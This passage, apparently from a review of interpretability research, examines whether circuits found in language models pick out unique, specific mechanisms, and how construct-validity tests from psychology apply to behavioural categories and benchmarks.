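*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to counting mechanisms by counting circuits. It uses a copying task in which the input is five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the same five words again. The model has to predict the target. The words are random, so the model cannot rely on their meaning.

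The variants differed in how common their words were in the models' training text. Four drew words from different frequency bands, and a control sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Running ACDC three times per condition, on fresh samples, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, the average overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366. Yet circuits from that model were almost as accurate on the other bands (86 per cent) as on their own (88 per cent). Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for this pattern, in which the edges alone might suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently.

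Only 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that looked specific to one band appeared in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82 per cent of the edges common to every condition. This is probably because the model has several routes that work equally well, so a small difference between samples can decide which one ACDC keeps.

To check that the test could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, while ablating the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse.

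They then applied their usual procedure to these six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In the frequency experiment, by contrast, edges supposedly specific to one band had raised accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as different as copying and recall, though it might miss a subtler difference.

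A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result, with circuits that transferred broadly between frequency bands.

### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and the other studies comes from differences in what they varied. A word's frequency makes no difference to how one should copy it, whereas adding a third person or asking about a later item in a list can change what the model has to work out. It would not be surprising if the model needed different mechanisms when the required reasoning changes, but not when only word frequency does.

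The transfer results also support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title states. They are good evidence that the model does not use one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones, but the examples might still divide by mechanism in some other way. If the model used two copying mechanisms equally often on rare and common words, every circuit would contain both and transfer well between frequency bands. Rai and colleagues' mixed circuits show that this can happen.

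One piece of supporting evidence is weaker than it seems. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the activations at the final position of one prompt with those from a prompt in another band, and the output almost always followed the replacement. The swap worked best in the later layers. In two of the four larger models, the best layer was the last, where the activations at the final position almost completely determine the output, so a successful swap there shows little about how the model arrived at the answer.

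What does survive is the warning about overlap, which Rai and colleagues' own figures support.

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two and three numbers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | No measurable loss in either direction |
| Copying across frequency bands, Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | Small average loss |
| IOI with names and with letters, GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | Clear loss in both directions |
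| Copying and a memorised table, small transformers | 0.21 | Edges specific to one rule do not help the other |

Findings that rest on overlap alone are the least secure, because two pairs of circuits can have similar overlaps (0.36 and 0.30) even though one pair is interchangeable and the other isn't. The two figures come from different methods, so only the broad pattern matters. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one prompt family works on another. Wu and colleagues also compared templates only by which edges matter. An overlap near zero is a much stronger hint than one of 0.36 that circuits are not interchangeable, but showing this would still require a transfer test. The work on entity binding and arithmetic heuristics does not rest on overlap alone, because it examined what the components compute.

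One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. One circuit may also simply be larger or better. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92 per cent accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72 per cent on rarer ones. By Rai and colleagues' standard, this would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In their agreement task, those circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of five models.

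Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of edges, so size cannot explain their one-way results, but circuit quality might explain some of them. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on IOI sentences that name the giver first, before the recipient, scored 0.89 on sentences with extra text. The circuit found on the sentences with extra text scored only 0.56 on them. If a circuit can do so badly on its own variant, we may learn little about the model from its failure on another. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence for separate mechanisms, although the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 in entity binding is large enough to need some explanation.

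### Explaining one prompt at a time

If a model may use several mechanisms for any group of prompts, one response is to explain each prompt separately. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using attribution graphs. A graph's nodes are mainly features that are active on one prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento.

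This avoids the averaging problem, and for some purposes it is enough. An engineer who wants to know why a model gave one harmful answer may not care whether the same mechanism would produce similar answers.

But such an explanation covers only one answer. The graph can show why the model answered "Austin", but not whether or why it usually gets state capitals right. Wu and colleagues observe that earlier work on single prompts gave little insight into how models handle a task as a whole, which is partly why researchers began to average over many prompts.

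Even the explanation of a single prompt relies on categories, because its labels come from grouping other texts. Researchers call something a Texas feature, for example, because it is active on many texts about Texas. When they replace Texas with California, they also assume that the two states play the same role in questions about capitals. Franco and colleagues use categories more openly, starting with single prompts and then grouping those with similar circuits into families.

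### An experiment to decide whether to split a label

The change from names to letters in IOI would be a good test case, because anyone can tell the two kinds of prompt apart without a circuit, so the split would not be circular. The mechanisms could plausibly differ, because in the letter prompts the word "Person" comes before each letter and again just before the answer, which may give the model an extra cue.

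Researchers would draw, say, five separate samples of each kind of prompt and find a circuit of the same size on each. They would then test all ten circuits on new prompts of both kinds and measure each circuit's error as |1 − f|, so that scoring too high counts against a circuit as much as scoring too low. For letters, the quantity of interest is

extra error = average error of names circuits on letters − average error of letter circuits on letters

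Suppose we test both sets of circuits on new letter prompts. The letter circuits have errors between 0.10 and 0.20, averaging 0.15, and the names circuits have errors between 0.35 and 0.45, averaging 0.40. The extra error is 0.25, and even the best names circuit does worse than the worst letter circuit. If the names circuits instead ranged from 0.10 to 0.45, the result would depend too much on the sample to justify a split. A split also requires that the letter circuits do clearly worse than the names circuits on new names prompts, and that both results hold under more than one kind of ablation. The same test should show no extra error between random halves of the names prompts, and a lot between IOI and addition.

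Even a clear failure in both directions would show only that the circuits differ, and different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Researchers could test whether the mechanism is shared by copying part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. In both kinds of prompt, the model may record whether the first or second person mentioned is the one who recurs. Researchers would look for this record in the middle layers, before the model has formed its answer, and copy it from a letter prompt into a names prompt where the other person recurs. If the answer switches to the other name, both kinds of prompt use the same record, and there is little reason to split IOI. If such swaps work within each kind of prompt but not between them, the case for two mechanisms is strong.

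The split between names and letters might still be in the wrong place. Sentences about "Captain Smith and Captain Jones" use names but repeat a word before each one. If the letter circuits work on these sentences and the names circuits do not, the prompts should instead be split by whether they repeat a word before each name or letter.

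## Do different behaviours have different circuits, and each only one?

Suppose the experiment on names and letters finds one circuit, C, that stays faithful on every kind of IOI prompt. C could still be a poor candidate for a bridge law such as "GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects by running C", because such a law also needs specificity and uniqueness. Specificity means that the circuit belongs to this behaviour and not to others. If ablating C harmed arithmetic just as badly, the model would need C for most tasks, and mentioning it would explain little about indirect objects. Uniqueness means that no other circuit would do as well. If another circuit, D, reproduced the behaviour equally well, there would be no reason to prefer C in the law.

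If two behaviours share a circuit (a lack of specificity), the lumping rule merges them. That may be sensible for similar tasks, but if the circuit also serves addition and science questions, the merged category covers most of what the model does. If one behaviour has two circuits (a lack of uniqueness), the splitting rule seems to call for two behaviours. But if both circuits work on every prompt, there is no way to divide the prompts between them. Multiple realisation across models is less of a problem, because each model can have its own local bridge law.

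### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one calculated by modified rules.

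For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components that they had kept for at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, so high reuse means that much the same parts matter from one prompt to the next. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and calculated

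specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
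| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are stable but hardly specific. Removing the circuit for addition harms addition about as much as removing the circuit for some other task does. Circuits made of neurons are specific, but most of the neurons that matter on one prompt do not matter on the next.

In a model with 230,000 neurons, each prompt's circuit has about 23,000, so a reuse of 3.9 per cent is roughly 900 neurons. If the method had picked neurons at random for each prompt, almost none would have appeared in the circuits for half of the prompts. The circuits therefore share a core of neurons, and removing it usually does a lot of damage. Removing the neuron-level circuit for IOI, however, left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

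The lack of specificity at the coarser level is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10 per cent of its components has 23. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. Two circuits that each consisted of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks would share at least 20, whatever the tasks. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin the model's performance on any task, which leaves little room for a gap.

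This cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and Subramani also took pairs of tasks and removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in the other's. Removing these components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they came from. Addition was the exception, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy when its components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25 per cent. Mean ablation gave much the same results as zero ablation.

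Their most troubling result is that a circuit's components depended more on the method researchers used than on the behaviour they were studying. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The gap is smaller with RelP as the standard, because its circuits for different tasks overlap less. Even so, anyone who uses overlap to merge or split behaviours would have to explain why the method matters more than the task.

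### Shared heads and shared algorithms

Researchers first welcomed shared components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) wrote *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* to answer the complaint that each circuit explains only one task. They reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with minor differences, a more favourable result than Wang and colleagues' brief look at that model had suggested. They then studied a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of the pencil.

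The IOI and Colored Objects tasks share 25 of the 32 heads counted as most important, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy a word from earlier in the text. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In IOI, the intermediate heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while in Colored Objects a different set of heads steers them towards the right colour.

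GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues took four heads that help with IOI by suppressing the wrong name and forced them to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent. The gain is weak evidence by itself, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads attended to. But the copying heads further on in the network also attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts, and this is better evidence.

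Li and Subramani object that a component common to two tasks may reflect a shared algorithm or may be necessary for every task. Merullo and colleagues had partly answered this by finding that the known circuit for deciding which of two numbers is greater shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit, but they compared only attention heads, and only in GPT-2 Small. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six of Li and Subramani's tasks were MLP blocks. Both studies may therefore be right, if models reuse attention heads for only some tasks but MLP blocks for almost all of them.

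Tasks can also share components because they require the same form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this limitation for two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

If IOI and Colored Objects do share an algorithm, one could merge them into a category such as "copying one of several candidates from the text". One can define that category without mentioning attention heads, and it suggests other tasks to test. Merging addition with science questions because both need the same MLP blocks would have neither advantage.

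### Every circuit in a small network

A search that returns one circuit doesn't show how many others would have passed the same test. Language models are too large to check every subgraph, but in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to do so. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

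They looked for four kinds of non-uniqueness and found all of them.

| What might be unique | Test | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Run each subgraph without the rest of the network | 85 subgraphs got every answer right |
| The reading of a circuit | Assign each neuron a logic gate that fits its activity | An average of 536 readings per circuit |
| The algorithm | Swap internal values, as in causal abstraction | Both of the two algorithms tested fitted perfectly |
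| The algorithm's location | Try different groups of neurons | 159 perfect placements for the two algorithms together |

Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. For example, one can compute XOR of a and b as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". Both give the same answers on all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. The 85 circuits do not depend on an alignment map, so the earlier problem with unrestricted maps cannot explain them.

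When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, although the trend was no longer clear beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a reduction, because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, so the figures for tiny networks may be a poor guide to them. But a larger network trained to distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1 had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

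I would not read too much into the size of these numbers. A subgraph passes the XOR test if it gives the right output for just four combinations of inputs, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. But enumeration does not depend on a search that might go wrong, so if many circuits pass, the test itself is too weak to pick out one.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be fine with several explanations if they all work. That answer suits a pluralist better than someone who wants mechanisms to set the categories, because the 85 circuits could support different ways of deciding which behaviours share a mechanism.

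### Two IOI circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2 Small. Their method gives each edge a switch and trains the switches so that the circuit does the task with few edges and the rest of the network cannot do it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for using the same edges:

loss = task error + λ_s × size + λ_c × incompleteness + λ_o × overlap

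The λs set how much each term counts. Each circuit had to work with everything outside it set to zero.

For IOI they found a circuit A with 1,158 edges and a circuit B with 1,289. Both favoured the right name on every test prompt, and they had 96 edges in common:

overlap = 96 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 96 / 2,351 ≈ 0.041

This overlap is roughly double the 46 or so edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. Even without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by only 0.185. The overlap is higher, at 0.642, if one counts components instead of edges, but each circuit contains about 70 per cent of all components, and random sets of that size would overlap by 0.54.

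Results for other methods were similar. ACDC returned different IOI circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer, which doesn't affect the model's computation. Edge attribution patching returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

These are good reasons to doubt that a published IOI circuit is the only possible one. It is less clear that A and B are two mechanisms working side by side in the intact model, as Chen and colleagues believe. When they removed only A, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. So although B works alone, its remaining edges do not compensate for the removal of A. The 96 edges that A and B share may be disproportionately important, or the rest of the network may overwhelm what remains of B.

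Another of their circuits may solve the task differently from the intact model. It has only three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to one late attention head, and from the head to the output. Alone, it gets 86.7 per cent of IOI prompts right. Wang and colleagues had classed the head as a Negative Name Mover because it lowers the logits of names it attends to. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. It would then lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once, leaving the other name, which is the right answer, with the higher logit. If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, whereas in the intact model the head attends selectively.

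When Chen and colleagues banned these three edges, their method found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but it did find good ones when they searched separately on prompts that mention the giver first and prompts that mention the giver second. They conclude that the three edges had seemed indispensable only because they had treated IOI as one task. A simpler explanation than IOI being two separate tasks is that each half is easier than the whole. If the giver is always the second person mentioned, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit can pick it by position without detecting that a name is repeated.

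They also offer a proof that rival circuits must exist. They argue that a network has many more subsets of edges than distinguishable effects on its outputs, so some subsets must have nearly the same effect. The proof assumes, among other things, that the edges' effects roughly add up. It also uses a simplified graph with one edge per component, which gives GPT-2 Small 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. Even if a circuit could affect the output for each prompt in only two distinguishable ways, 156 prompts would allow 2¹⁵⁶ combinations, and the subsets would no longer outnumber the effects. The proof therefore does not apply to datasets of the usual size for this model, and the experiments are better evidence.

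### Deciding whether two interpretations are the same

Two circuits that carry out the same computation need not be competing explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits, for instance, shared few edges but were largely interchangeable. A bridge law could then refer to the computation rather than the edges, if researchers can tell when two computations are the same.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list every such network, so they approximate the test:

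1. Take two models and make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
2. Check whether a variant of the first model has internal activations more like those of another variant of the same model than like those of a variant of the second model. Then do the same starting from the second model.
3. Repeat this n times, and count the number of comparisons, s, in which the variants of the same model are more alike.

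The score, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With n = 100, there are 200 comparisons. If the models share an interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s is about 100 and the score is about 1. If variants of the same model are always more alike, s is 200 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 small transformers for each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. So the score seems to detect partial similarity, which is useful because mechanisms are rarely either identical or unrelated.

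On IOI, earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the circuit research, but models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations alike for reasons unrelated to IOI.

The test also needs a circuit to start from, because researchers make the variants by altering whatever lies outside that circuit. If GPT-2 Small has both circuit A and circuit B, the choice of starting circuit could change the variants and perhaps the scores. Comparing interpretations therefore does not yet solve the uniqueness problem, but it does give researchers a way to investigate whether A and B differ in anything but their edges.

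### Categories, units or methods

If the behavioural categories are wrong, that may explain some failures of specificity, such as the overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, but it explains little of the non-uniqueness. If IOI is really several behaviours, a search may return a different mixture of their circuits each time. In their 2026 work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues showed that averaging attribution scores over pooled examples can mix several mechanisms into one circuit. Circuits should then become more stable as researchers narrow the category. But edge attribution patching was unstable even when only the names varied, and it is hard to imagine a narrower category than that. XOR is about as simple as a behaviour can be, and it had 85 circuits.

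The units of description may be wrong. An MLP block can do many jobs, so circuits made of blocks will overlap even when the tasks are unrelated. For specificity, this explanation has the most direct support, because Li and Subramani raised the gap from 0.7 to 29.4 points by changing only the units and keeping the tasks, models and method the same. But they have not found a unit that is both stable and specific. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

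The search methods are clearly unreliable too, since ACDC's results depend on the order of the heads. But a perfect search would not have helped with XOR, where Méloux and colleagues examined every subgraph. The problem there was that a circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a more demanding description of the behaviour would help, by leaving less room for rival circuits. They used a method that trains a switch for each edge. When an IOI circuit only had to get the task right, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token on the same prompts, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34.

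Researchers could separate the three readings by building known mechanisms into networks and then varying the method, the units and the prompts one at a time. If one method recovers 30 per cent of a known circuit and another recovers 90 per cent from the same prompts and units, the first method was the problem. If every method does badly until the units match the parts the researchers built, the units were the problem. If the methods succeed only after the researchers separate prompts that use two different built-in mechanisms, the category was too broad.

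Nobody knows the right answer for GPT-2 Small, but researchers could test A and B on prompts that neither search used. When both names recur, the intact model ranks the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time. Suppose A makes mistakes on 25 per cent of these prompts, mostly the same ones as the model, while B makes mistakes on 60 per cent. A would then match the model better than B, and the circuit would have seemed non-unique only because the earlier prompts were too easy. If both matched the model's mistakes here and on other new prompts, researchers could copy internal values from one circuit into the other to see whether they store the same record of the repeated name. If they do, a bridge law could refer to that record instead of to either set of edges.

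## Can behavioural evidence alone make a category secure?

Comparing circuits A and B makes sense only if identifying indirect objects is one behaviour. A network may contain many circuits that pass the same test, so it would help if the evidence that this is one behaviour didn't depend on which circuit a search returns. Psychologists have long needed evidence of this kind, because they mostly study abilities and traits without examining the brain.

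### Four tests

Psychologists call an attribute that they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, a "construct". A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct it is supposed to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates this with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety, because X correlates at 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

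The same reasoning suggests four tests for a behavioural category, none of which requires looking inside the network:

1. Rewording: results should stay much the same when the wording changes in ways that ought not to matter.
2. Agreement: different measures of the same ability should give similar results. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
3. Separation: measures of different abilities should agree less than measures of the same one. This is discriminant validity.
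4. Prediction: the category should support correct predictions about cases that nobody used to draw it up.

In an invented example, researchers give 50 language models two addition tests and two spelling tests. The addition tests correlate at 0.80 with each other, as do the spelling tests. If the addition tests correlate with the spelling tests at only 0.20, the scores support two categories. If they correlate at 0.78, the agreement between the two addition tests is not evidence of a specific ability to add, because almost any two tests would have agreed.

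A failure is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree do not, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

They nonetheless thought that such evidence could accumulate until a category was better supported than the observations that first suggested it. Like Chang, they cited the thermometer, which people came to trust more than touch. They thought linking psychological constructs to neuroanatomy was a rather minor part of validation. If they are right, independence of evidence is at least possible, and whether a given category has it depends on the test results.

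### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to do better on later parts of it, without any change to the model's parameters. It is a good test case because researchers have measured it in two ways and found different mechanisms.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it by how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones. With the sign arranged so that a higher number means more learning, the measure is

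token-loss difference = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

If the average loss falls from 3.0 at token 50 to 2.6 at token 500, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^(3.0 − 2.6) ≈ 1.5, as a geometric average), because loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

Olsson and colleagues linked this measure to induction heads. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and makes that continuation more likely. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story, the head promotes "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor the heads until the researchers altered the architecture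 so that a single layer could do what an induction head does. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues presented their conclusion as a hypothesis.

The other measure is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and then a new question. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used ten examples per prompt and averaged accuracy over 19 tasks. They compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find the FV heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task and inserted the average into prompts whose example answers had been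 shuffled. A head scores highly if inserting this average helps to restore the right answer.

The two kinds of head are mostly distinct. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five.

They then mean-ablated heads of each kind. At first, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which seemed to support the earlier view. But heads that score highly as one kind tend to score fairly highly as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, sparing the top FV heads when they removed induction heads and vice versa.

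| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Little more damage than random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | A large drop | The smaller effect in the same models |

The pattern depends on model size. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, and in larger models their effects on the token-loss difference were closer together. Even so, "induction heads cause in-context learning" describes the token-loss difference much better than it describes few-shot accuracy.

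### Whether outputs would have been enough

Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because, unlike few-shot performance, it does not depend on a choice of tasks. They assumed that the two measures correlate on average, which the agreement test would have checked.

It would probably have raised doubts. Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training after its early rise, and was about the same in models of very different sizes. Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy began to improve at around the time induction heads appeared, but kept rising throughout training. The two studies used different models, so this is not a direct comparison, but anyone could make one by scoring a single model at several points in its training. The results might look like these invented figures:

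| Stage of training | Token-loss difference | Few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before induction heads form | 0.10 | 5% |
| Just after | 0.40 | 20% |
| Halfway | 0.40 | 35% |
| End | 0.40 | 50% |

In the last three rows, one measure rises by 30 percentage points while the other stays the same, so someone who saw only the first two rows would wrongly conclude that the measures agree.

This would not quite prove that there are two abilities. As Olsson and colleagues note, the model also gets better at predicting token 50 during training, and the same reduction in loss is probably harder to achieve when the loss is already lower. Few-shot learning and the use of long contexts could therefore be improving together while the token-loss difference stays flat.

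Examining what each measure requires would have helped here. Olsson and colleagues examined the opening of a *Harry Potter* novel and found that most of the early change in the model's predictions concerned repeated text. The model became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Copying cannot supply a country's capital if the capital does not appear in the prompt. Researchers could have used the model's outputs alone to measure the loss separately for tokens that continue a repeated sequence and for other tokens, and to check which of the two tracks few-shot accuracy.

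So behavioural evidence could probably have separated the two measures, but the ablations made the case stronger. A change of scale cannot easily explain why removing one set of heads does more damage to one measure and removing another set does more damage to the other. But if Yin and Steinhardt had used only the token-loss difference, the ablations would have given them no reason to give up the claim about induction heads. The first round of ablations was also misleading until they allowed for heads that do both jobs, so evidence from inside the network needed as much care as behavioural evidence.

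Researchers are still introducing new measures of in-context learning. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures it with a composite score from several few-shot benchmarks, and zeroes the most induction-like heads to see how much that score depends on them. Adding the benchmark scores together assumes that they measure the same thing.

### How well benchmarks pass

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a scoring rule, so the task datasets used in circuit research are small benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53 per cent gave some evidence of construct validity, 35 per cent compared their benchmark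 with others for similar abilities, and only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a benchmark can fail the prediction test. Exams taken without a calculator use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of how it will do on problems that need the same reasoning but have awkward numbers. They also recommend including reworded versions of questions. Human exams rarely need these, but tests of language models do because minor changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers.

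The review covers what benchmark designers reported. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks pass the agreement and separation tests. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what the designers said each one measured, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models.

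Benchmarks of the same capability, such as knowledge or reasoning, agreed well with each other, but mostly agreed just as well with benchmarks of other capabilities. The same was true of individual answers. Desai and colleagues tested whether a statistical model could predict which questions a language model gets right on two benchmarks from a single ability score, or needed a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores improved the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for pairs with one of each. The improvement for mixed pairs lies between the other two, so these results give no reason to treat knowledge and reasoning as different abilities.

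Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Scores on benchmarks for bias or refusal often correlated poorly even with scores on others in the same group, and some correlated better with scores on tests of something else. In one question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, Maria and John go to the gym and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly, and BBQ accuracy correlates better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

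Question format also affected how the tests ranked the models. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked them more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. Circuit researchers are likely to face the same difficulty, since they usually score tasks by comparing the logits of a few possible next tokens on templated prompts. A correlation between scores on IOI and another such task could therefore come from their shared format.

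### Factors across models

Factor analysis extends the agreement and separation tests to many scores at once. It assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, explain why the scores correlate:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's scores, f is the model's position on each factor, L gives the weight of each factor in each score, and e is what remains. A common way to choose the number of factors is to keep only those that account for more variation than the matching factor in random data.

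Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two factor analyses, by Burnell and colleagues (2023) and by Ilić and Gignac (2024), and an analysis by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that uses principal components, a related method. He adds his own analysis of the 19 subtasks of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten standard benchmarks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses eight safety benchmarks.

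| Analysis | Language models | Scores | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Leaderboard subtasks | 2, one of them general |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | 3 components, the first with about 80% of the variance |
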